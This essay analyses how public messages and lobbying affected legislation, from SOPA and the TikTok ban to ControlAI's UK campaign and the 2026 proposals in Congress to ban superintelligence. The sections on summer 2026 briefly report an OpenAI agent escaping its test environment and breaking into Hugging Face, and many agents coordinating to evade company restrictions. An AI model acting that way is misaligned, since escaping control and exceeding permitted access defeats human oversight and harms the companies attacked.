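### How much did the technology companies matter?

Benkler and colleagues analysed 9,757 online stories and pages about the bills and traced the links between them. They conclude that specialist news sites, campaign groups and individuals built the opposition before the largest companies joined. In December 2011, for example, a single Reddit user started a boycott of Go Daddy, a company that registers website addresses, and Go Daddy withdrew its support for SOPA the next day. Benkler and colleagues therefore disagree with observers who thought Google and Facebook had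 simply become powerful enough to beat Hollywood at lobbying.

The links are good evidence of who shaped the public argument but much weaker evidence of why senators changed their minds, because they leave out private meetings, calls and emails, as Benkler and colleagues acknowledge. Benkler had argued for years that the internet gives ordinary people more influence over public debate, so the conclusion suited his view.

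Both accounts are probably partly right. Volunteers and small groups developed the case against the bills, but they could not have reached millions of people in a day without Google's home page and Wikipedia. Wikipedia is a nonprofit, and more than 2,000 of its contributors took part in the decision to shut it down. AI-safety groups would struggle to find comparable help, since some of the companies with the largest audiences are developing the systems these groups want to restrict.

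### TikTok's calls to Congress

On 5 March 2024, members of the House introduced a bill to ban TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, sold it. According to Axios' *Furious Congress plows forward with TikTok bill after user revolt* (2024), the following night TikTok began showing its users a notice about a "total ban". TikTok asked them for their ZIP code and directed them to phone their representative and ask for a no vote.

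Semafor's *TikTok campaign against ban backfires* (2024) reported that some offices received as many as 50 calls. That is more than twice the 22 per legislator that seemed to be enough in Michigan. One aide told Axios that the calls were so disruptive that the office had turned off its phones, which could have kept constituents with urgent problems from getting through.

The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the bill 50 to 0 on 7 March, the day after the calls began. The full House passed it 352 to 65 six days later, according to the committee's *E&C Members Lead on Protecting Americans’ Data and National Security* (2024). President Biden signed a revised version in April.

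Several members said the calls had helped the bill. Mike Gallagher, one of its authors, told reporters, "In a weird way it almost proves the point". Techdirt's *When Viral Advocacy Fails* reports that the committee's chair, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, said the calls had exposed how well TikTok could "manipulate and target a message". Newser quotes another Republican, Bob Latta, as saying, "I think TikTok made our case for us today."

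These three members already supported the bill, so it suited them to say the campaign had backfired. The White House and the Speaker of the House supported it too, and Latta said the House had been working on the issue for over a year. The bill might well have passed just as easily if nobody had called. The best evidence of harm is a Politico report, relayed by Semafor, that the calls had enraged members who were previously undecided. The calls failed to stop the bill, but nobody seems to have published a count of members' positions before and after them, as ProPublica did in 2012, so we don't know whether they lost TikTok any votes.

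### Why it is easier to block a bill than to pass one

A bill in Congress usually has to pass a committee and a full vote in both the House and the Senate, and then get the president's signature. Its opponents need to stop it at only one of these stages. In the Senate, 41 of the 100 members can usually prevent a vote, so PIPA's opponents did not need a majority. Reid postponed the test vote when the bill's supporters appeared to lack the required 60 votes.

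Suppose a bill has a 70 per cent chance of getting through each of the five stages, and the stages are independent. Its chance of becoming law is 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent. Making success certain at one stage would raise that chance only to 24 per cent, while making failure certain at one stage would reduce it to zero. Real stages are not independent, because a bill that is popular in one chamber is often popular in the other, but supporters still have to win at every stage.

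Friends of the Earth faced fewer obstacles than a group seeking a federal law in the US. A British government with a majority controls most of the parliamentary timetable and can usually pass its own bills, so the campaign mainly had to persuade ministers. No single person in Washington could get the Sanders–Casar bill passed that way, and the companies that object to it would have the easier task of blocking it.

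A successful block may not last, however. Six months after Wyden stopped the first piracy bill, its supporters introduced PIPA, and opponents had to mobilise again. Once a law passes, it stays in force until a majority votes to repeal it, which gives its supporters an advantage.

The Climate Change Act outlasted the campaign for it. Friends of the Earth never found an equally attractive follow-up to the Big Ask. Staff who had given up other work for the campaign wanted the group to return to subjects such as wildlife and food, and public interest in the environment fell during the financial crisis. But the Act still required governments to set five-year carbon budgets, which limit emissions, and an independent committee continued to report on their progress.

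The agreement between the parties has since broken down. In October 2025 the Conservatives promised to repeal the Act if they won a majority, according to Ward (2025), in *Badenoch makes false claims in attack on Climate Change Act*. Self (2026), in *Badenoch orders Tory candidates to sign ‘covenant’ on leaving ECHR*, reports that on 27 November 2026 the party's leader, Kemi Badenoch, required every candidate to commit to repealing it. The Act has survived for 18 years, but it depends on support from several parties and is vulnerable when one of them withdraws that support.

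### Other differences between the campaigns

| | Big Ask | Piracy bills | TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Pass a law | Stop two bills | Stop one bill |
| Next vote when people made contact | None scheduled at first | Senate test vote in six days | Committee vote the next day |
| Allies in the legislature | MPs from three parties, later including Cameron | Wyden and others, with an alternative bill | None among the 50 who voted in committee |
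| Organisation beyond the messages | Staff, local groups and a coalition | 17 months of work by many groups, then large companies | Mainly the company itself |
| Result | Act passed, 463 to 3 | Both bills shelved | Bill passed the House, 352 to 65 |

A scheduled vote gives people a clear reason to act, but it does not seem to determine whether a campaign succeeds. The SOPA protesters and TikTok both had a scheduled vote, and only the protesters succeeded. The Big Ask began without one and also succeeded. In the People's Vote experiment, warning supporters about a deadline did not get more of them to write.

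Allies and organisation fit the results better. In 2012 Wyden's holds gave opponents time to organise, and undecided members could join colleagues from both parties who had already publicly opposed the bills. TikTok's users started calling less than a day before the committee voted, and none of the 50 members voted their way.

The callers' apparent independence may also have mattered. All three campaigns prompted people to act and made it easy. TikTok's callers were real people, unlike many of the supposed authors of the net neutrality comments, but their calls followed a notice in a Chinese-owned app that the bill's supporters feared could manipulate Americans. The notice warned of a ban without mentioning that TikTok could stay if ByteDance sold it, so members of Congress could easily dismiss the callers as misinformed. Objections to the piracy bills came from law professors, conservative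 activists, liberal bloggers and video game developers, so it was harder to blame one company for them.

Three hand-picked cases can't show what makes a campaign succeed. They differ in too many ways, and the two successful campaigns had both allies and organisation, so we can't separate the effects of those advantages. All three are also famous because their results were striking. A fair sample would include the many campaigns that sent legislators large numbers of messages but changed nothing.

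Friends of the Earth's earlier campaigns for laws on home energy and road traffic are a slightly better comparison. They used much the same constituency lobbying, with much less success, but they were smaller and relied on bills from individual MPs instead of asking the government to introduce one. Either difference, or Cameron's need for a new image, could explain why the Big Ask did better.

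## ControlAI's campaign in the UK Parliament

Friends of the Earth won its climate law after about 200,000 people contacted their MPs. ControlAI, by contrast, has relied mainly on a few paid staff, who meet lawmakers privately, tell them that superintelligence could cause human extinction and ask them to sign a statement. It also has an online tool that helps members of the public ask their MP for a law against developing superintelligence.

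The fullest account of the campaign is an evaluation that lgonza and a co-author posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. ControlAI began contacting UK lawmakers in December 2024 with no connections in Parliament, and about three of its 9 to 15 staff did this work. By 5 May 2026 they had held more than 160 meetings, and 125 lawmakers had signed. Of the signatories, 93 sat in Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 in the devolved legislatures.

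The demands in the statement are weaker than those in the online tool. Signatories agree that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security" and that the UK should deliver on its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI, but they don't call for a ban. The government itself made that promise, so a Labour MP who signs is asking her party to keep its word, which is much easier than opposing it. The evaluation rates this a "high" level of commitment, which seems generous.

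About 48.5 per cent of the lawmakers who were not already supporters signed after a meeting. At that rate, 160 meetings would produce about 78 signatures. The other lawmakers, about 47, must have signed without a meeting or before it started, perhaps in reply to an email from staff or at a colleague's suggestion. So meetings probably account for most of the signatures, but not nearly all.

### What the emails contributed

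ControlAI's mailing list has more than 200,000 subscribers, about 50,000 of them in the UK. By May 2026 the UK subscribers had sent over 10,000 emails to politicians. lgonza and the co-author estimate that the emails directly produced 5 to 10 of the 125 signatures, or 4 to 8 per cent. That is one signature for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails.

Other campaigns apparently needed far fewer messages. Bergan's estimate for New Hampshire works out at one vote per 15 emails. By the time 412 MPs had signed the Big Ask motion, 130,000 people had contacted their MPs, about 316 for each signature. But staff and allied groups persuaded some of those MPs, so public contact doesn't account for all 412 signatures.

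The emails compare better with the briefings if we count hours. ControlAI tells people to allow one to three minutes per email, so 10,000 emails would have taken between 170 and 500 hours, or 17 to 100 hours per signature. Three staff working 1,700 hours a year for 16 months put in about 6,800 hours, or nearly 60 for each of the other signatures. The comparison is rough because the staff also worked on debates and legislation, and building the mailing list cost money. Still, the emails may have taken no more time per signature than the meetings did, and volunteers sent them.

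We also can't cleanly separate the effects of the two channels. An MP who agrees to a briefing because she received a dozen emails would count as a success for the briefing, which would make the emails look less useful than they were. Emails would look more useful than they were if an MP signed after receiving one but a colleague had already persuaded her. Subscribers sent few emails before the second half of 2025, so those emails can't have caused many of the early signatures.

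ControlAI could find out more by choosing constituencies at random and asking only subscribers there to write to their MP before its staff request a meeting. It has around 77 subscribers per constituency. At the response rate of the People's Vote emails, each request would lead to about three emails per MP, the same number the New Hampshire legislators received.

### Did 30,000 people write more than once?

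ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, posting as Andrea (2026), reported much larger totals for the US and UK combined, with 30,000 people sending 160,000 messages by January 2026, an average of 5.3 each. Repeat visits to the tool would be good evidence of lasting involvement, but this average doesn't establish them, because an American who writes to both her senators and her representative sends three messages in one visit.

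If every sender were American and wrote to all three of their members of Congress each time, the average sender would have used the tool 1.8 times. If a quarter of the senders were British and wrote only to their MP, the average would be about 2.1. Some people therefore probably used the tool more than once, unless it also sends messages to other officials.

Most people may still have used the tool only once. In the all-American case, if 27,000 of the 30,000 wrote once, the other 3,000 would need to have written about nine times each to produce the reported total. That campaign would be in a different position from one in which 30,000 people each wrote twice. Andrea gives only the totals, which are consistent with either pattern.

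The messages also went mostly to the US, where the campaign has achieved less. If British subscribers sent around 10,000 of the 160,000 messages, American lawmakers received more than nine-tenths of them. But ControlAI assembled a coalition of lawmakers in Britain, where it had about three staff working on Parliament for 16 months, compared with the equivalent of 1.2 staff working on Congress for nine months. This contrast fits the view that meetings matter more than messages, but it is far from proof, since it is harder to get a hearing in Congress.

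### Was the campaign unusually efficient?

lgonza and the co-author conclude that ControlAI's work in Parliament is among the fastest and most resource-efficient advocacy campaigns they found in recent British history. They have a clear conflict of interest, which they disclose. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped to found. ControlAI supplied much of the data and commented on a draft.

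They also chose the eight comparison campaigns, picking well-known and fairly successful ones, which if anything makes the comparison harder for ControlAI. A bigger problem is that the campaigns counted different things. One collected pledges from voters, another collected them from local councillors, and a third counted members of parliamentary groups over 40 years. Only a few sought the support of individual MPs and peers for a particular proposal.

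The table compares ControlAI with three of those. Zero Hour campaigns for a climate and nature bill, and the People's Pledge sought a referendum on EU membership. The last column gives the number of signatories per year of staff time spent on Parliament, using the evaluation's staffing estimates.

| Campaign | Westminster signatories | Time taken | Staff working on Parliament | Signatories per staff-year |
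|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 93 | 16 months | About 3 | 23 |
| Zero Hour | 246 | 5.5 years | 1–2 | 22–45 |
| People's Pledge | 87 | 12 months | 3–5 | 17–29 |
| The Big Ask | 412 | 18 months | 10–20 | 14–27 |

On this measure, ControlAI did about as well as the others. Counting its 32 signatories from the devolved legislatures would raise its figure to 31, still within Zero Hour's range. ControlAI was faster than Zero Hour in calendar time, but the Big Ask had the support of more than 200 MPs in its first seven weeks. The claim that ControlAI was exceptionally efficient therefore looks too strong.

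Matching these campaigns was still an achievement, because climate change and Europe were familiar subjects with many existing supporters in Parliament, and Zero Hour has 75,523 registered supporters. When ControlAI began, only one sitting legislator anywhere, the US representative Ted Lieu, had signed a statement about extinction from AI.

A list of names can also shrink quickly. The evaluation gives the example of the Conservative Environment Network, which had more than 130 MPs at its peak and 49 after the party's defeat in 2024. ControlAI's list is less vulnerable to one party's defeat, because its signatories come from several parties and about half of those in Westminster are peers, who don't stand for election. But peers can usually only delay a bill that the Commons wants, and they cannot force the government to introduce one.

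### Experiments on lobbyists' briefings

ControlAI has no comparison group of similar lawmakers it chose not to brief. Camp and colleagues included such a group in their four experiments with American state legislators and found that lobbyists' information made no difference.

Only one of the experiments used meetings. In a southern state, a disabled veteran who was well known in the legislature tried to win support for 16 bills to help veterans. The researchers assigned him 24 legislators at random. He met 22 of them in person and briefed each on four of the bills, also chosen at random. A member of the legislature's staff gave the same information to a different group. The researchers counted how often legislators co-sponsored the bills.

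| Briefing from | Share who co-sponsored | Effect after adjustment | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 16.3% | | |
| The veteran | 13.5% | −1.2 points | −5 to +3 |
| The staff member | 26.7% | +4.0 points | −2 to +10 |

The adjustment matters because two popular bills came up unusually often in the staff member's briefings and inflated the raw figure. Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators trust a neutral staff member more than an advocate. They may be right, and an earlier experiment with the same staff member found an increase of about 5 points. But the range for the estimate in this experiment includes zero.

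In the other three experiments, professional lobbyists for colleges emailed legislators information sheets, in one case also sending them by post, and asked the legislators to tweet their support for funding. No more than 3.4 per cent of any group did so. With so few tweets, a modest effect could easily have gone unnoticed.

ControlAI's meetings could still be effective despite these results. The lobbyists studied gave technical details of proposals already moving through the legislature, and many recipients probably already had a view on veterans or colleges. ControlAI's staff often meet lawmakers who have never heard that superintelligence might be dangerous, so they have more room to change minds. Camp and colleagues suggest that lobbying may have more influence earlier on, when legislators are deciding what to work on and how to word it.

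The outcomes differ too. A legislator could co-sponsor a veterans bill without any briefing, and about one in six did. Almost nobody would sign ControlAI's statement unless the campaign asked them to, so it can fairly take credit for the signatures. We don't know whether the briefings changed anything else, such as how the signatories vote. We also can't assume that half of all lawmakers would sign after a meeting, because the veteran met nearly everyone on his randomly chosen list, while ControlAI meets those who accept an invitation, and they are probably more open to the message.

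Camp and colleagues also mention an experiment by other researchers in which lobbyists won support by taking legislators' aides to dinner, but not by talking to them in the capitol building. The setting apparently mattered more than the information. If ControlAI's meetings work, personal contact could be part of the reason.

ControlAI plans to work in every G7 country and could test its method there with little extra effort, since it has to approach lawmakers in some order anyway. If it chose that order at random, researchers could compare the speeches and amendments of lawmakers it met in the first six months with those of lawmakers it had not yet invited.

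### Access to ministers

ControlAI mainly briefs backbenchers and peers, while AI companies talk to the ministers who decide which bills the government will introduce. lgonza and the co-author searched official records for late 2024 to the end of 2025 and counted at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the industry or its allies, compared with about one for ControlAI. At the science and technology department, which leads on AI policy, the industry and its allies had 314 meetings and ControlAI had none. Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind had 37 meetings there, more than the 28 held by all groups from outside the industry.

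Ministers have ordinary reasons to meet large employers, and many of these meetings may have had nothing to do with safety rules. The count also leaves out companies' informal contacts with officials and ControlAI's main activity, meeting MPs, who don't have to disclose whom they meet. But the imbalance is so large that these gaps hardly matter. A minister hears about the benefits of AI several times a week, but might hear about the risk of extinction only when a backbencher raises it.

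### Debates without votes

Two debates in the House of Lords were among the campaign's first results. In one, on 29 January 2026, the Labour peer Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked whether the government would propose an international moratorium on superintelligence. According to the official record, Hansard's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), he began by thanking ControlAI for its support, and another speaker complained that ministers had promised binding regulation in July 2024 and had since produced "neither consultation nor draft legislation". Debates of this kind end with a minister's reply and no vote.

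ControlAI then helped Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, draft an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a government bill about protecting essential services from attack. The amendment, known as NC12 or the "kill switch", would have let the government give itself the power to shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Ministers could have used this power only if they had reasonable grounds to believe that AI had contributed to a security failure that posed a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale harm to human life. They would have had to explain their decision to Parliament within seven days. Data centres would have had to install shutdown equipment and rehearse a shutdown.

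NC12 would also have required a report every six months on the possible causes of such emergencies, including "superintelligent AI". ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* presents this as potentially the first legal definition of superintelligence. The clause was otherwise quite modest because it would not have stopped anyone from building such a system.

Sobel tabled it in March 2026, and 11 other MPs from three parties signed it. About 46 MPs had signed ControlAI's statement, so even if all 11 were among them, only about a quarter of the statement's signatories took this further step.

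The Commons debated NC12 on 16 June, together with more than a dozen other proposed clauses that Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) sets out in full. MPs voted on three amendments that day, but not on NC12, according to a summary on Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) page. The bill then passed its final stage in the Commons without it. Many backbench amendments never reach a vote, so we can infer little from the lack of one about how many MPs agreed with Sobel. He would very probably have lost, though, since the government defeated all three amendments that MPs voted on, the closest by 246 to 162.

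### The government's position since the summer

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent had escaped its test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Sobel cited the incident in The House's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI* and urged the Lords to take up his amendment in the autumn. In early September, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reported that peers were calling for powers of this kind.

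By then ministers were considering their own controls. Howse (2026), in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*, reported on 4 September that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. On 19 October the government tabled an amendment to the cyber bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, criticises what appears to be the same clause for giving ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products.

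Inspecting and testing AI systems falls short of shutting them down, but it is closer to binding regulation than anything the government had proposed when the peers complained in January. ControlAI may deserve some of the credit. NC12 had put AI emergencies on the agenda for this bill, and Lord Clement-Jones, a supporter of the campaign, had joined Baroness Kidron in proposing an amendment to find out whether the bill covered AI models, as UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* shows. But an AI system had also just broken into a company, which would have given any government a reason to act. Nobody outside the government can say how much each mattered.

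The campaign has made no visible progress with ministers on superintelligence itself. On 8 September, Sobel introduced a bill, written by ControlAI, to ban the development of superintelligence in the UK. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support it. Stan reports that they included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. If all the signatories were among the 93 Westminster lawmakers on ControlAI's list in May, about three-quarters of that group had moved from asking for regulation to asking for a ban. That would be a clear escalation among lawmakers, but some signatories may not have been on the May list.

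The government opposes the bill, which was due for a second reading on 13 November. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills from individual MPs very rarely become law because Parliament gives them little time. Sobel has said his bill may not produce an international agreement by itself but would force the government to face the threat.

ControlAI seems to be gaining new signatories more slowly. It reported more than 110 by January 2026 and 125 in May. At the end of July, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) still put the number at "more than 125". Perhaps that figure was out of date, or staff were spending their time on legislation instead. The most sympathetic lawmakers may also have signed first.

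Signatories don't all want the same thing, either. Luciana Berger, a Labour peer who leads the campaign in the Lords, told Ahmed that success would mean formal recognition of the threat, guardrails against it, and serious investment in Britain's own AI industry, which ministers can provide without restricting anyone.

The government has given AI more attention since Burnham took office, and the AI minister now attends cabinet. When asked in July about AI legislation, a minister pointed to a bill on "regulation for growth" and to the AI Security Institute, the state body that tests advanced models (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) found that the government was still struggling to agree how far its rules should go and which risks they should cover.

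### Keeping supporters active

ControlAI needs supporters who will still write to MPs the next time it has an amendment to promote. It directs people with five minutes a week to spare to MicroCommit, a service that tries to make political action a habit. Someone who did every task would spend about four hours and 20 minutes a year. The regular reminders probably help, given that nearly all of the People's Vote supporters who wrote to their MPs did so within three days of being asked.

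How much such a service achieves depends on how many people drop out. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 users, if 2 per cent of those remaining give up each week, about 590 will still be active after six months. If 10 per cent give up each week, only about 65 will be, even though the same number signed up.

Torchbearer Community asks more of its members. It trains volunteers to use ControlAI's approach of telling lawmakers and other influential people about the risk directly and asking them to take a public position. This is closer to what Han calls organising than MicroCommit's solitary tasks are. lgonza and the co-author plan to study how well these volunteers do, which would help show whether the approach works for other people or depends on ControlAI's particular staff.

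PauseAI UK, the British branch of the movement to halt the most advanced AI development, puts most of its effort into volunteers. It runs social events, trains organisers and has local groups that give talks and request meetings with their MPs. Its online platform, Catalyse, offers newcomers simple actions and then larger projects. The group also lobbies. More than 60 politicians signed its 2025 letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking safety commitments, and it helped to arrange a Commons debate on AI safety that December. According to Hansard, the MP who opened the debate thanked two PauseAI UK members for helping him prepare.

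PauseAI UK says that attendance at its protests has doubled roughly every seven months. By early 2025 its largest protest had drawn fewer than 50 people, and in February 2026 about 300 marched past technology companies' offices in London. Only about half of the marchers came with PauseAI, because it organised the march with Pull the Plug, a group concerned with AI's existing harms. PauseAI UK hopes that a million people would march if there were an AI disaster. Without one, attendance would take nearly seven years to reach a million at the current rate of doubling.

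None of the three groups appears to have published retention figures, such as the share of users who still complete tasks after six months or the share of marchers who had marched before. Rising attendance doesn't measure retention. At least 250 of the 300 people who marched in February had not attended any one of the group's protests a year earlier, so the growth came mostly from recruitment.

Keeping volunteers also takes paid staff. PauseAI UK costs about £100,000 a year to run, and its international parent could pay for it only until the end of June 2026. Shortly before that date, an appeal to supporters had raised about £5,000.

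## The extinction warnings of September 2026 and the response in Congress

On 1 July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a budget bill of a clause that would have blocked states from regulating AI. The House had passed a version of the clause that would have blocked them for ten years. AI-safety groups opposed the clause because Congress had passed no safety law of its own, so states were the governments most likely to restrict AI companies.

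The clause came close to surviving in a weaker form, despite the lopsided vote. *Who really won the moratorium fight?*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, recounts that Senator Marsha Blackburn agreed to a compromise with Ted Cruz, the clause's main champion, and abandoned it about a day later. Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats, so Democrats needed only four Republican votes to strike the clause. Once it was clear that they had the votes, Cruz voted to remove it too.

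Republican senators had several reasons to defect. Seventeen Republican governors had objected to the clause, as had 40 state attorneys general from both parties, and populists such as Josh Hawley already distrusted technology companies. Campaign groups also urged the public to contact senators, but nobody seems to have published a count of the messages. The state officials probably mattered more than the messages did. They stood to lose control over their own laws, and a Republican senator could side with her governor without appearing to break with her party. Messages from the public may have helped sway a senator like Blackburn. Opponents also had the easier task of blocking a measure rather than passing one.

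The victory also needed defending again the following year. On 14 September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a draft Senate safety bill would override state AI laws.

### The ban came before the resignation

On 3 September 2026, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, though he had previously called for a pause in AI development.

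Five days later Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI, publicly resigned from Anthropic after four months there. He wrote that AI's developers sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the end of the decade. His post had more than 70 million views by the following evening, according to PBS News Hour.

The post and the petitions that followed it cannot have caused the bill, because Sanders and Casar had already announced it. They gave their reasons in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office. According to the release, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all acknowledged cases of their AI escaping control and hacking other companies. Its main example is the July incident at OpenAI, which the company took nearly two weeks to notice. More than 1,000 AI agents got onto the internet, sent each other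 tens of thousands of messages and worked together to get round the company's restrictions.

Earlier online campaigning could have influenced Sanders, but he already wanted a pause and may have received few of the campaign's messages. ControlAI's users had sent about 150,000 messages to American lawmakers by January. Vermont has only about 0.2 per cent of the US population, so if those users were spread evenly across the country and each wrote to three offices, Sanders would have received fewer than 100 messages.

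### Alarm among members, and little urgency among leaders

Coxon's post changed the mood in Congress. On 11 September, Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that dozens of members, mostly Democrats, had called for urgent action. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI. Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, proposed a select committee, a temporary panel that would work only on AI and have its own staff.

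The post was persuasive partly because Coxon gave up his job and his equity in the company to write it, a sacrifice that signing a petition doesn't require. Two researchers still at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly agreed that AI could cause human extinction, although the claim was probably uncomfortable for their employer. Lawmakers had good reason to think that all three were sincere.

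They may be sincere and still be wrong. One senior Democrat on a House committee told Solender, "I think he's wrong", and added that people who make such extreme predictions usually lose credibility. Yet this lawmaker supported a select committee, partly because it would spare other members' staff from having to learn about AI in depth. Campaigns that lead with extinction may likewise lose credibility with some members but still win their support for modest steps.

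The people who controlled the schedule were much less moved. The House was due to sit for only four more days before the November election. *Mike Johnson urged to cancel House recess over AI warnings* (Solender, 2026) describes a letter asking the Speaker to keep members in Washington until Congress made progress on AI safeguards. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, drafted the letter, which two other Democrats had signed and which was still circulating at the time of the report.

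Johnson instead scheduled a vote on data centres and electricity bills. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI companies "can self-police" and that a moratorium would cost America its lead over China. President Trump called the issue a "hoax". Republican senators did not discuss AI regulation in depth at their weekly policy lunch on 15 September, a week after the post.

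Some governors moved faster than Congress. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that Gavin Newsom of California had signed an order to speed up a state law on independent oversight of AI companies. Wes Moore of Maryland also announced a plan. Both may run for president in 2028, so they had a reason to be seen acting on a subject in the news. Their responses also show why safety groups had fought to keep the states free to regulate.

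### Five proposals for one problem

Members who wanted to act disagreed on what to do. They had at least five proposals to choose from, and Roll Call judged that none had enough support to advance.

| Proposal | Main sponsors | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders, Casar | Ban superintelligence; pause advanced AI until a new agency has rules in place |
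| AI Kill Switch Act | Ted Lieu (Democrat), Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | Require a way to shut down powerful models; let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns |
| FRONTIER Act | Jay Obernolte (Republican), Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Make large developers publish safety plans; block state laws on AI development for three years |
| Testing bill | Hawley (Republican), Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) | Have the Energy Department test advanced AI for risks, including loss of control |
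| Senate draft | Cruz and John Thune (Republicans), Amy Klobuchar (Democrat) | Give AI companies a duty of care; let the government block unsafe models; override state AI laws |

AI-safety advocates also disagree with one another. Some dislike the FRONTIER Act because of its limit on state laws. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

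That makes a general message hard for an office to interpret. A constituent who asks her senator to "regulate AI" could be supporting any of the five. The senator could truthfully reply that he is working on a bill to do that, even if the bill would cancel her state's stricter law. A message that names one bill, as the calls in Michigan did, avoids this problem.

### The case against a ban

Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, responded to the Sanders–Casar announcement in a statement. He argued that a ban would sacrifice benefits such as faster medical research, that the worst risks are still speculative, and that China would carry on without the United States and gain a strategic advantage.

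Casar says the bill would not pause all AI and that he too hopes for medical breakthroughs, but its definitions are broad. Sanders and Casar's bill summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Most people would not call a system superintelligent if it only matched humans. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released a model called Astra, which its president said might already count as artificial general intelligence, a term for AI about as capable as a person. A regulator could conclude that the ban covers products already on sale. Castro's description of the bill as "sweeping" is therefore fair, though its sponsors could fix this by narrowing the wording.

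His second argument is weaker than it would have been a year earlier, because AI systems have since broken into real companies. But a break-in falls far short of extinction, and nobody can show in advance that superintelligence would be fatal. Supporters of a ban reply that waiting for proof makes no sense if the proof would be a catastrophe. The two sides disagree mainly about who should have to prove their case, and more incidents of the same size probably wouldn't settle that.

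The argument about China seems the strongest. The bill directs the government to seek international agreements, but the American ban and pause would take effect whether or not other countries agreed. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the technology industry, object to a mandatory pause for this reason. How much a pause would hurt the United States depends partly on the size of its lead. Trump told the United Nations in September that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot". If he is right, American companies could pause briefly and stay ahead, but a permanent ban would eventually fail unless China accepted one too.

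The Associated Press reported that the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Unusually, several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it. One of them, Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, said the most likely outcome on the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity".

### How many people signed

On 10 September, two days after Coxon's post, people started at least two letters to Congress on Resistbot, the text-message petition service. *Ban Artificial Superintelligence and Pause Advanced AI Development!* asks senators to co-sponsor the Sanders bill. *Enact AI Regulations Now!!* quotes Coxon and asks for regulation in general. A much larger petition, *AI Insiders Put the Odds of Human Extinction at 10 Percent*, came from Care2, a commercial petition site. It links to news articles from 13 and 14 September, so it probably opened in the middle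 of the month.

| Petition | Signatures | Counted on |
|---|---|---|
| Resistbot letter asking senators to co-sponsor the ban | 645 | 18 September |
| Resistbot letter asking for AI regulation | 1,577 | 29 September |
| Resistbot letter supporting the Sanders–Casar bill | 1,893 | Late September |
| Care2 petition for a binding safety law | 29,455 | 26 October |

Together these come to 33,570 signatures, or roughly one for every 2,100 views of Coxon's post. Some people may have signed more than one, and many of the views must have come from outside the United States. The Care2 total compares well with the British petitions on AI, few of which passed 10,000 signatures. But Care2 says it has more than 45 million members, so fewer than one in 1,500 of them signed.

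The Resistbot letters would have added little to the mail Congress receives. If every signer's letter went to three offices, the three letters together would have produced about 12,000 messages. Congress gets around 1.6 million communications in an average week, so the letters would have added less than 1 per cent to a single week's mail, and they arrived over several weeks.

Paid promotion also affects the counts. Resistbot lets anyone pay to text a letter to its other users, at an estimated $10 for 160 people. A well-funded letter can therefore reach a higher count than an unpromoted one with broader appeal.

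Care2 addressed its petition to Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune. If the signers were all American and spread in proportion to population, Cruz would have had about 2,700 constituents among them, Klobuchar 500 and Thune, who represents South Dakota, about 80. These senators were also an odd choice because they were already writing a bill. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on 10 September that their draft was the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. A petition might have encouraged them to finish it, but it was no guide to settling their differences over what the bill should contain.

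According to the same report, AI companies and advocacy organisations were already giving Senate staff comments on the text, which the public had not seen. The first Resistbot letters opened that same day. The established groups were much better placed because they could suggest changes to clauses, a kind of influence that even a large number of signatures does not provide.

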